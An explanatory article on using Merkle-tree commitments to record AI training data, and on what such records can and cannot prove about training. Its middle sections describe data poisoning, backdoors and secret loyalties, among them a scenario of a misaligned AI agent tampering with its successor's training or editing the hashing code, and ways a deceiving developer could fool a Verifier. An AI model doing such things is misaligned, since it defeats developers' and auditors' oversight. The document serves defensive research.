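# Merkle-tree records of training data: what they can prove about how a model was trained

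## What a Merkle record of training data is and what it is asked to show

A Merkle record of training data is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data a developer says it used to train an AI model. The developer runs every document through a hash function, combines the hashes pair by pair in a tree, and publishes the single hash at the top, called the root. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer, devised the structure in the late 1970s. With the hash function SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long whether the tree holds four documents or a billion. Anyone who later receives one of those documents can check it against the root, so the developer cannot replace it without detection.

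Outsiders currently mostly take a developer's word for what went into a model. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) describes a gap between these requirements and any mechanism to ensure that the summaries are accurate. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou et al., 2026), which presents a scheme for proving how a provider trained a decision-tree model, lists what a dishonest provider could do without its clients noticing: supply a hand-made model, mix in unauthorised data, or skip parts of the training. A developer may also distrust its own pipeline, since someone else could have secretly added data to it. In any check of training data, the Trainer trains the model and makes claims about its data, and the Verifier checks those claims. The Verifier may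 be an auditor, a regulator or the developer's own security team.

### How data becomes weights

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute predictions from text. Training sets the weights. The training program usually starts from random weights, takes a batch of documents, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the model's prediction for each next token. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Each adjustment is called a step. The batch leaves only a small change spread across the weights, and later steps add their own changes. Researchers can extract some passages from a finished model, but, as Shen and colleagues point out, not every item. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a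 crash does not lose the whole run.

Developers run this loop in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, uses general text. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. Improvements increasingly come from the stages after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report. A record that covered only pretraining would therefore leave out much of the training that shapes a current model's behaviour.

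*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the particulars of a small real run. It starts from OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters from the research institute AI2, at pretraining step 1,907,359, and goes on from there:

| Stage | Data | Steps | Checkpoint every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining ("mid-training") | about 50 billion tokens, in batches of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens | 23,852 | 1,000 steps |
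| Fine-tuning | 861,812 examples, each used twice | 13,466 | 1,000 steps |
| Preference training (pairs of a better and a worse answer) | 371,767 pairs | 2,905 | 500 steps |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 29,689 prompts, then 7,499 | 2,604 per round | 200 steps |

In the last stage, the model generates 16 responses to each of 48 prompts at every step, which makes 768 responses a step and about two million a round. Because the model writes these responses during the stage, a list of prompts made beforehand contains none of them.

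The example run is an invented training run with numbers simple enough for arithmetic by hand. The model has 7 billion parameters. Pretraining uses one billion documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 trillion tokens in all. It takes 500,000 steps of 2,000 documents, and each document appears in exactly one step. Fine-tuning on one million examples follows, and then a reinforcement-learning stage. At four bytes per token, the pretraining text fills 8 terabytes. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint takes 14 gigabytes, and a Trainer who saved one every 1,000 pretraining steps would end up with 500 of them. The example run is fairly small. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training.

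### Hashes, commitments and a tree of four items

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A file's owner can therefore share the hash in place of the file before they are willing to share the file itself.

Cryptographers call a published value of this kind a commitment. It fixes data that the owner can reveal later but not change. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose private model has passed an audit. A customer wants to know that the company still uses the audited model. If the company committed to the model during the audit, it can later prove that an answer came from that model. This works because the commitment is binding, meaning that nobody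 can feasibly open it to two different contents, and hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the content.

A bare hash binds its publisher to the data but does not fully hide it, because anyone who holds a copy of a public web page can hash it and compare the result with a published hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for pricing training data, mixes a random number into the hash of the model weights to hide them as well, but hashes documents without one.

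A Merkle tree extends the idea from one file to many. With four items, A to D, and H for the hash function, it looks like this:

```
                    Root = H(P, Q)
                   /              \
          P = H(a, b)            Q = H(c, d)
          /        \             /        \
     a = H(A)   b = H(B)    c = H(C)   d = H(D)
        |          |           |          |
     item A     item B      item C     item D
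```

Suppose the Trainer has published the root and the Verifier wants to know whether item C is in the tree. The Trainer hands over C and two hashes, d and P. The Verifier hashes C to get c, hashes c with d to get Q, and hashes P with Q. If the result equals the published root, C was in the tree. The pair (d, P) is called an inclusion proof. To pass off an altered C, someone would need to find a different file, or a different pair of hashes, that still leads to the same root. The hash function makes this infeasible if the Trainer built the tree carefully. The Trainer does not reveal items A, B or D.

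An inclusion proof grows very slowly with the number of documents. The example run has a billion documents, so its tree needs 30 levels (2 to the power of 30 is about 1.07 billion), and the proof for one document consists of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Much of the appeal comes from this small size, because the Verifier can spot-check an 8-terabyte corpus by receiving only the documents it checks and a 960-byte proof for each.

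### Training as a function

To see what such a record leaves open, write the whole of training as one equation:

final weights = Train(initial weights, program, ordered batches, randomness)

The program includes all the training code, such as the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning rate and the filters. The order of the batches matters because the same documents in a different order give different weights. The randomness includes the program's seeds and the hardware's rounding noise. Because of this noise, even two honest runs end at slightly different weights unless the Trainer takes special precautions.

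The literature uses close variants of the same formula. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) treats a model as the output of a public learning algorithm on a dataset and some training randomness. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the model owner publishes a task before work begins. The task specifies the initial model, the dataset, the number of steps, and a policy that fixes the optimiser, loss function, batch size and preprocessing. The model and the dataset are too large to publish on a blockchain, so the owner publishes their Merkle roots instead.

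A root in this scheme fixes an input of the function but is not evidence that anyone ran the function on that input. The equation has four inputs, and unrecorded data can enter through more than one of them. If a Trainer records every batch truthfully but starts from weights that somebody else trained on unlisted text, the record omits all of that text. If a Verifier knew all four inputs and could establish that the equation holds exactly, no data outside those inputs could have affected the output, because the inputs determine it. Much of the technical work on training records is an attempt to get close to that level of assurance without repeating the run.

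### Two meanings of "complete" and "sound"

A Merkle root over documents is one part of a lineage record, which is the committed account of the data, transformations and parent models that went into a model. Whether that account is true and whether a given method of checking it works are separate questions. Each has its own pair of properties, but both pairs are called completeness and soundness.

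| Property | It holds when | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Record completeness | everything that influenced the weights is in the lineage record | the Trainer used data outside the record |
| Record soundness | the Trainer used everything in the lineage record as the record states | the Trainer listed data and skipped it |
| Protocol completeness | an honest Trainer passes the Verifier's check | the Verifier rejects an honest Trainer |
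| Protocol soundness | a Trainer making a false claim fails the check, except with a small stated probability | the Verifier accepts a false claim |

The record properties correspond to what Shen and colleagues call recall (whether the developer disclosed all the data it used) and precision (whether it used the data it disclosed). The protocol properties come from cryptography. Melissaris and colleagues state them for proofs of training: an honest Trainer can always produce a valid proof, and anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training algorithm yields the model. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), an honest Trainer passes with probability 1, while a Trainer whose record contains at least k invalid steps passes with at most a probability that depends on k and the settings of the check.

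The most important case here combines a failure of record completeness with a failure of protocol soundness. Suppose the Trainer in the example run trained on 1,000 extra documents and left them out of the tree, making the record incomplete. The Verifier then asks for all one billion listed documents, rebuilds the tree, gets the published root and signs a statement that the model was trained on nothing else. The protocol is unsound because the Verifier has accepted a false claim. If the Trainer had claimed only that it had committed to one billion documents, the Verifier would have been right to accept after the same check. Soundness therefore depends on the claim being checked, and readers learn very little from a report that calls a check sound without naming that claim.

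The record properties also differ in how hard they are to test. To test record soundness, the Verifier can draw documents from the record at random and look for signs that the Trainer used them. Testing record completeness means looking for training data that is not in the record. Shen and colleagues note that researchers have methods for testing whether a particular suspect dataset went unreported, but that confirming a developer reported everything is very difficult without knowing which data to test for. In the example run, the 1,000 extra documents make up a millionth of the corpus, and the root is the same whether or not the Trainer used them.

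### The definition of Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formally defines the problem as Proof-of-Training-Data. It builds on Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to let a developer show that it had spent the computation needed to train a model (*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024). Proof-of-Learning only has to withstand cheats who use less computation than the original training run, but a Trainer with something to hide may be willing to spend heavily to hide it, so Proof-of-Training-Data has to withstand cheats with any feasible amount of computing power.

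In the definition an honest Trainer takes an ordered dataset D\* and settings M\*, which include the choice of model, the optimiser and the random seeds. It runs the training and obtains final weights W\* and a witness J\*, meaning supporting evidence about the computation; Choi and colleagues use the series of checkpoints. The protocol must then satisfy two inequalities:

- Given the true D\*, M\*, J\* and W\*, the Verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
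- Given the same W\* with a false account (D, M, J), in which D differs from D\*, the Verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible method the Trainer used to make the account up.

The error in protocol completeness, δ₁, is the chance that an honest run is rejected. A regulator who checked 200 honest runs with δ₁ at 0.01 should expect to reject two of them wrongly. The error in protocol soundness, δ₂, is the chance that a lie about the data is accepted. Both must be far below one half. The condition that D differs from D\* is met if the Trainer leaves out even one document it used or lists even one it never used.

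Choi and colleagues derive two conditions that a protocol must meet in practice. Uniqueness requires that the Trainer cannot find, even with a great deal of time, a second dataset and settings that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints. Faithfulness requires that the Verifier can detect a series of checkpoints that could not have come from training on the reported data. Without uniqueness, a Trainer could claim that the run began from the finished weights and used hardly any data, and the checkpoints would all be consistent with one another. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the Trainer derive the random seed from the hashes of all the data items, and the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of one document therefore changes the prescribed order, which no longer matches the checkpoints.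 They suggest computing the seed with a Merkle tree so that the Trainer can reveal only part of the data.

They offer a "toolkit of heuristic approaches", not a provably correct protocol. Their experiments support the tools against the attacks they tried, but the tools still fall far short of the definition where small amounts of data matter. A check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few points, so they aim to catch false accounts that change a substantial fraction of the data. They list inserted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off) among the things their method cannot yet find. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, so it cannot cover the last stage of the example run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*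 adds that the protocol has been tested only against single attacks, not combinations, and only on language models.

Later work has moved towards proving theorems, but it has other limits. Liu and Sharma's guarantees rest on stated assumptions, and their fast implementation also assumes that the Trainer cannot forge or extract an obfuscated program that signs the record. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training that rely on cryptography alone as only beginning to reach formal definitions and prototypes.

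### Three claims that a root seems to support

People who propose Merkle records tend to run together three statements about the data:

- Commitment: the Trainer fixed this set of items no later than the moment it published the root.
- Training: these items, and no others, produced the model.
- Provenance: the true origin and history of each item are what the record gives for it.

A root by itself supports only the commitment claim, but an IBM patent treats it as support for the training claim too. *Merkle-enhanced training data audit process* (Cuomo and Dolph, 2026) describes a tree over a training set, with the root stored in the model's metadata. The patent's first claim ends with "verifying that the result is informed by the specific data element", which is done by checking, with a Merkle proof, that the element is in the dataset. A successful proof doesn't establish that the element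 informed the result. A Trainer could build a tree over a billion licensed documents, train on a different billion, and store the root of the licensed ones in the metadata. Every inclusion proof for the licensed documents would succeed, even though none of them had informed the model's output.

Xu and colleagues come closer to separating the claims, but not consistently. They write that the root binds the trainer "to the exact dataset used", but it binds the trainer only to the dataset the trainer hashed. Elsewhere they acknowledge that their records establish integrity but don't show that the training was done correctly. In their training ledger, the root covers document identifiers. Unless each identifier is derived from a hash of the document's text, a trainer could change the text without changing the root, and the root would then commit the trainer only to a list of identifiers.

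The provenance claim can be false even when the other two are true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each example together with a note of its source, licence and preprocessing, so the Trainer cannot later change its account of where an example came from. But the hash fixes the note whether or not it is accurate, and Shen and colleagues observe that querying a model cannot reveal whether the people in the data gave their consent. Suppose that a supplier to the example run delivers an encyclopaedia article with one paragraph altered, under a label that names the encyclopaedia. The Trainer, unaware of the change, hashes the article, lists it and trains on it. The record is complete and the inclusion proof is valid, but the label is wrong and the model has been trained on the altered paragraph.

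## Who could add data to a training run, and at which point

A Merkle-tree record's usefulness against poisoned data (data placed in training to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want) depends on who adds the data and when. The supplier's altered encyclopaedia article reached the example run before the Trainer built the tree, so the root covers the altered text. If somebody with access to the training servers had instead altered a clean article the day after the Trainer published the root, the model would have learned from the altered version, but the tree would cover the clean one. Anyone who hashed the file on the server could then see that it did not match the tree. The altered paragraph would do the same harm in both cases, but the record helps to expose only the change on the server.

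### Four adversaries

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS, lists nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main attackers. It separates sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. It rates nation-states as the most likely to try, and insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely. It leaves out financially motivated criminals because ransomware or stealing a model's weights would pay better.

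For a record of training data, an adversary's access matters more than their identity. An intelligence service could post text on the public web, steal an engineer's password or recruit an employee, and each would leave a different trace. The four kinds of adversary, sorted by access, are an outsider, an insider or intruder, an AI agent inside the developer's systems, and a developer who deceives an outside Verifier.

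An outsider can only publish text and hope that the Trainer collects it, usually to slant the model's answers or plant a backdoor. The Trainer keeps the record, which should protect both the Trainer and the people who use its model. Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Any single page is unlikely to enter the training data, since outsiders control neither the crawler nor the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated poisoned comments on crawled web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in a training corpus. At that rate, placing 250 documents would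 take about 190,000 pages, which they think automated commenting could manage.

An insider or intruder can reach the training pipeline, including the stored data, the filters and the code that assembles batches. The attacker might be a disgruntled employee, a foreign recruit or a hacker with stolen credentials. The Trainer again keeps the record and needs protection, but this adversary may be able to write to it. Banerjee and Aarne expect such attacks to succeed more often than an outsider's, because someone who can read the filtering code can prepare data that passes the filters. They also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because they worry more about the public internet than their own staff.

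An AI agent that writes code or generates data for the developer has much of an insider's access. The main worry in *AI Integrity* is that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developer did not intend, might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. An agent could also act for a human who has compromised it. As with a human insider, the Trainer keeps the record and the record should protect the Trainer, but the agent may have written the software that produces the record.

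Agents now write a great deal of the software at AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne cite 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, which is out of date for the AI laboratories, and mention that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attributed all of his code contributions in December 2025 to AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't measure how much of that code handles training data. But a security team at such a company can't assume that a human wrote the data loader, the filter or the hashing script, so it would have to run the hashing somewhere the agents can't edit.

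A deceiving developer controls the data, the training and the record, and wants an outside Verifier to accept a false account of them. It may want to hide text it had no right to use, or a behaviour it deliberately built into the model. The record should protect the Verifier and everyone who relies on the Verifier's conclusions, such as customers and regulators. The developer's internal access controls don't protect them, because the developer sets those controls.

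*AI Integrity* is mostly about attacks on honest companies, but its passage on executives comes close to the case of a deceiving developer. Banerjee and Aarne write that a chief executive can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. If an executive secretly poisoned a model, the company as a whole would still be honest, but the staff checking the record would work for the person they had to catch. An outside Verifier would be better placed to catch the executive if it had received the root before the executive could revise the record.

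### Before commitment, after commitment, or outside the record

Suppose an adversary wants 250 poisoned documents to influence the model in the example run, where the tree covers the billion pretraining documents.

The poisoned documents may already be in the corpus when the Trainer hashes it. The root is then valid even though 250 of the billion documents in the tree are poisoned. If an investigator later suspects a particular document, the Trainer can use the root to prove that the document was in the corpus, and nobody can remove it from the record undetected.

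The adversary could instead replace 250 files after the Trainer hashes a clean corpus but before training reads them. The published root still matches the original files, so anyone who hashes each document as the training program reads it will find 250 that do not match. A later check could miss the change. The example run reads each document in exactly one of its 500,000 steps, so an altered file needs to be in place only for that step. If the adversary then restores the original, a check of the stored files a week later will find nothing wrong.

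The poison can also arrive by a route that the record does not cover. In the example run, this could be the fine-tuning set, the reinforcement-learning stage or the initial weights. An adversary could also skip the training run and replace the finished model with a poisoned one, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and regular checks of the deployed weights to guard against this. In all these cases the billion documents match their hashes, and the training program may have read every one as recorded, so the root over those documents shows no sign of the poison.

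When the poison enters before commitment, the record can be both complete and sound. Replacing files after commitment breaks both properties, because the model was trained on 250 documents that are missing from the record and not on 250 that are in it. Adding data from outside the record breaks only completeness.

The table lists what a bare Merkle root shows in each case. With a bare root, the Verifier has the root, the listed documents and their inclusion proofs, but no evidence about the training itself.

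| Adversary | Poison enters before commitment | Poison enters between commitment and use | Poison enters outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A valid root that includes the poison | Usually out of reach. If the Trainer hashes web pages and later downloads them again for training, a fresh hash exposes any change | Nothing, for example if the Trainer also trains on user feedback that it does not record |
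| Insider or intruder | A valid root that includes the poison, under whatever source label the insider gave it | An unchanged root. Hashing documents as training reads them exposes the swap, unless the insider controls that check | Nothing, for example if the insider adds fine-tuning examples or swaps a checkpoint |
| AI agent | A valid root that includes the poison, which may be text the agent wrote as ordinary training data | An unchanged root. Hashing documents as training reads them exposes the swap, unless the agent can edit the hashing code | Nothing, for example if the agent changes the program that scores answers in reinforcement learning |
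| Deceiving developer | A valid root over whatever the developer chose to list | An unchanged root. The developer can show the Verifier the committed files and train on others | Nothing, for example if the developer starts from weights trained on unlisted text |

A Merkle root alone therefore helps catch an attack in progress only if the adversary changes data after commitment and someone other than the adversary does the checking. An honest developer can arrange an independent check by assigning it to a separate team on separate machines. If the developer is deceptive, a Verifier cannot arrange such a check, because the developer's own machines read the data. The Verifier then also needs evidence that connects the listed documents to the weights.

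The outsider's row also depends on what the Trainer hashed. Some datasets list web addresses without including the text, and researchers have shown that an attacker can buy expired addresses and change what they serve. If the Trainer hashed only the addresses, the record would still match after the text changed.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned documents in the training data matters. Until recently, researchers measured poison as a percentage, which implied that large models are fairly safe from outsiders, since even 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is more text than most attackers could place. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch,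 each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text. They used three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues used the poisoned documents to train a simple backdoor into the model, so that it would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text looks, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. It made little difference that the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter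 model's training tokens.

In the example run, 250 poisoned documents in one billion would be one in four million, and one would turn up every 2,000 steps on average. Souly and colleagues didn't test a ratio this low. Their 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 140 billion tokens, while the example run trains a model of the same size on 2 trillion, about 14 times as many. Their results still make it plausible that 250 documents would be enough for the gibberish backdoor.

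The behaviour they tested, producing gibberish, was also easy because it takes no judgement. They chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

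Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later stages of training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then trained the models as agents to operate a computer's command line, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's command when it met a trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a capability evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

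At a poison rate of 0.1%, however, the corpus held roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, the attack failed in all five of their runs. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts when given 32 attempts at each, and smaller models did so on 0.1% or none. These low-dose figures come from single runs and are erratic: with 50,000 documents, one 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8%. The document counts also aren't directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because the poisoned documents in the agent experiments were only about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680. But 2,500 short documents contain slightly more poisoned text than 250 long ones, and they still had very little effect. The figure of 250 is therefore good evidence about one crude backdoor, but it shouldn't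 be quoted as the number of documents needed for any backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found that raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success of an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a case where clean data did matter, in models trained to reply in German to "Michael" but not to control prompts. With 100,000 clean examples, one 8-billion-parameter model stopped replying in German to the name when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. At 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the behaviour once a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. At 1,500, the behaviour persisted with up to 400,000 clean examples. So a roughly constant number of poisoned examples may be enough only above some minimum, which varies with the model, the behaviour and the training settings.

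Even the less alarming numbers are a problem for a record of training data, because the 1,000 unlisted documents in the earlier example would be four times the 250 that the gibberish backdoor needed. For the agent backdoor, 0.1% of the example run would be a million documents. An outsider would struggle to place that many, and a million unrecorded files would be much easier to notice than 250. An insider who can write to storage could add them more easily.

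### Forethought's three plans

The most direct argument for recording all training data comes from Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note published in January. Its author is mainly concerned with secret loyalties, where a model covertly works for a particular person or group. The loyalty might be active all the time or only after a password. The note also considers a password that removes a model's safety guardrails, which an insider could use to get help with planting a loyalty in later models. It compares three levels of security at an AI company:

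| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit the trained model for hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Track all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

The author suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C. Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the deployed model with one trained to be disloyal, without poisoning any data. Plan B prevents this, but auditors still have the very hard task of finding a hidden behaviour in a finished model without knowing the password, the hidden goal or the data that produced it. The author expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient and treats it as a stopgap while a company builds Plan A.

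With tracking, an attacker can no longer add unrecorded data to the training run. The poison has to be added before commitment, so the recorded corpus contains it and the company can filter it before training. The company can also keep the corpus to guide a later audit. If an auditor finds that a model behaves oddly around a certain name, for example, the auditor can search the data for that name.

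Forethought describes this note as rough and has less confidence in it than in its other work. The claim that Plan B will fail is a forecast. To test it, Forethought proposes experiments in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect the poison, with or without access to the data. Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan B gets the largest share because companies are most likely to be relying on it if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

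Plan A would not stop all poisoning either. An attacker who can study the company's filters might write poison that passes them, and one with access to a half-trained model might produce data that looks harmless but still changes the model's behaviour. The author suggests keeping the filters secret and accepting data generated during training only if the company has tracked and vetted where it came from.

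A Merkle tree can reveal whether someone has altered the record, as Plan A requires, but it can't show that the record is complete. The plan also assumes that the company is honest and wants to catch the attacker. A dishonest developer could claim to follow Plan A and hand over an unaltered record of data other than what it trained on.

### Which versions of the threat need more capable models

Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three levels. At the lowest level, a model shows a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. At the middle level, a model has a basic backdoor, which is harder to find because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. Attackers can already build one. At the highest level, a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty makes its own plans for its principal (the person or group it serves) across many situations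 and hides its actions. Banerjee and Aarne judge that models at the time lacked the abilities for this but might acquire them in the near future.

The Forethought note puts the threshold at AI systems that do AI research as well as human experts. In its main scenario, a company has handed nearly all of its research to a model with a secret loyalty. The model tampers with development so that its successors share the loyalty, and eventually all of the company's most capable systems serve the same person. The first adversary is a human insider who poisons the original model, and the second is that model, now an AI agent with inside access. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which is a step in this direction but falls well short of running the research.

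Researchers disagree about how well today's defences would cope with the simpler versions. The note's author thinks that black-box audits, which test only a model's behaviour, could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers can already train openly available models to have proof-of-concept loyalties that evade such audits. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the loyalties demonstrated so far are narrow and appear under specific conditions, while a model that pursued a hidden goal all the time would give auditors many more chances to notice.

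The position paper proposes five research directions: building example models with known loyalties, testing existing detection methods on them, finding out which ways of planting a loyalty work in practice, protecting the monitoring systems from the same attacks, and looking for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training. The paper argues that defenders have an advantage here that they lack against misalignment in general, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. Auditors can therefore list likely beneficiaries and check how the model treats each of them.

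Developers cannot put off recording their training data, even though most of the catastrophic scenarios lie in the future. Forethought's author points out that if defenders turn out to need a record of all training data, companies may have to start building the infrastructure well before the danger arrives. A Trainer cannot reconstruct a trustworthy record years after a run if nobody committed to the original files at the time, because the files may have changed since. The gap would also affect later models. If a model whose training data was never recorded wrote training data for its successor, the successor's tree could list all of those documents correctly without showing what the older model had learned from.

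## Building the tree so that a recorded item cannot be changed

A Merkle root is useful only if everyone who rebuilds the tree from the same data gets the same root, and nobody can get that root from different data. A good hash function alone guarantees neither. The Trainer also has to decide how to turn documents into bytes, what counts as one item, how to combine the hashes and when to publish the result. Bitcoin's design contained two mistakes of this kind despite its sound hash function, and designs for training records have repeated both.

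### From documents to leaves

The Trainer first fixes one exact encoding. Two files can look identical on a screen but differ in their bytes, because Unicode has two ways of writing "é" and Windows and Linux end their lines differently. If the Trainer hashes one version and an auditor later hashes the other, an accurate record fails the check. A written rule for character encoding, line endings and field order prevents this. Xu and colleagues use such a rule for model weights: they write the fields in a fixed order and round every number to eight decimal places. Rounding makes the hash repeatable, but it also gives the same hash to two models whose weights round to the same values. Text needs no rounding, so the Trainer can hash its exact bytes.

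The encoding also has to mark where each field ends. A fine-tuning example has a prompt and an answer. If the Trainer joins them without a marker, the prompt "AB" with the answer "C" produces the same bytes as the prompt "A" with the answer "BC". Developers usually fine-tune a model to produce only the answer, so moving the boundary changes what the model learns but not the hash. The Trainer can prevent this by writing the length of each field in front of it.

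Next, the Trainer chooses what each leaf, or bottom-level hash, should cover. With one document per leaf, a publisher can ask for proof about a particular article. With one token sequence per leaf, the record matches the model's input, but a sequence may hold the end of one document and the start of another, so publishers would struggle to find their text. With one batch per leaf, the example run needs only 500,000 leaves and 19 levels, and the record shows which documents the Trainer assigned to each step. But to check a single document, the Verifier would need all 2,000 documents in its batch, or 16 megabytes of text. The Trainer can avoid this by building a small tree over the documents in each batch and using its root as the batch's leaf. Each small tree adds 11 levels to the 19 above it, for a total of 30, the same as a single tree over all the documents.

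If an item is easy to guess, someone can recover it from its hash by hashing guesses until one matches. A medical record that holds only a name and a test result has few possible values, so somebody with a list of names could try every combination. They could get a hash to compare against from a routine inclusion proof, which contains the hash of the neighbouring item. To prevent this, the Trainer can add a secret random value, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) does this for clinical studies, where each participant keeps the salt for their own record. Every item needs a separate salt, because the Trainer has to reveal the salt when it proves that an item is in the tree, and revealing a shared salt would expose all the other items to guessing. Salting also means that the author of a public web page can no longer hash the page and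 look for it among the leaves without the Trainer's help.

### From leaves to a root

The Trainer then combines the leaves in pairs, and it should hash leaves and inner nodes under different labels. The standard method comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the current specification, put a zero byte in front of every leaf and a one byte in front of every inner node. With a salt added, and with ‖ for joining bytes end to end, the rule is:

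```
leaf        =  H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ item)
inner node  =  H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

Without the labels, somebody can pass off a leaf as an inner node. Suppose the Trainer lists a 64-byte item made up of the hashes of two other documents, X and Y, side by side. This item has the same hash as an inner node above X and Y. The Trainer could tell one Verifier that the position holds 64 bytes of meaningless data and prove to another that X is in the tree, and the root would match both accounts.

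Bitcoin's tree has this weakness. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin’s Merkle Root Construction* (2019) describes how an attacker could craft a genuine 64-byte transaction whose second half equals the hash of a fake one, and then "prove" the fake transaction to a light client, a program that checks proofs without downloading whole blocks. Bitcoin's rules on transaction contents mean this attack takes a lot of computation. The note estimates about 2^81 hash attempts, plus another 2^40 to set up the payment, and cites other analyses that put the work at 2^72 and 2^60. These are all far below the roughly 2^128 attempts needed to find two transactions with the same hash. *Revisiting Bitcoin’s Merkle Tree Security* shows how such forged proofs could remove everyone's voting power in Core Chain, a blockchain that relies on a Bitcoin light client. A training record that accepts any bytes as an item lacks Bitcoin's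 restrictions on contents, so the same attack would take almost no computation.

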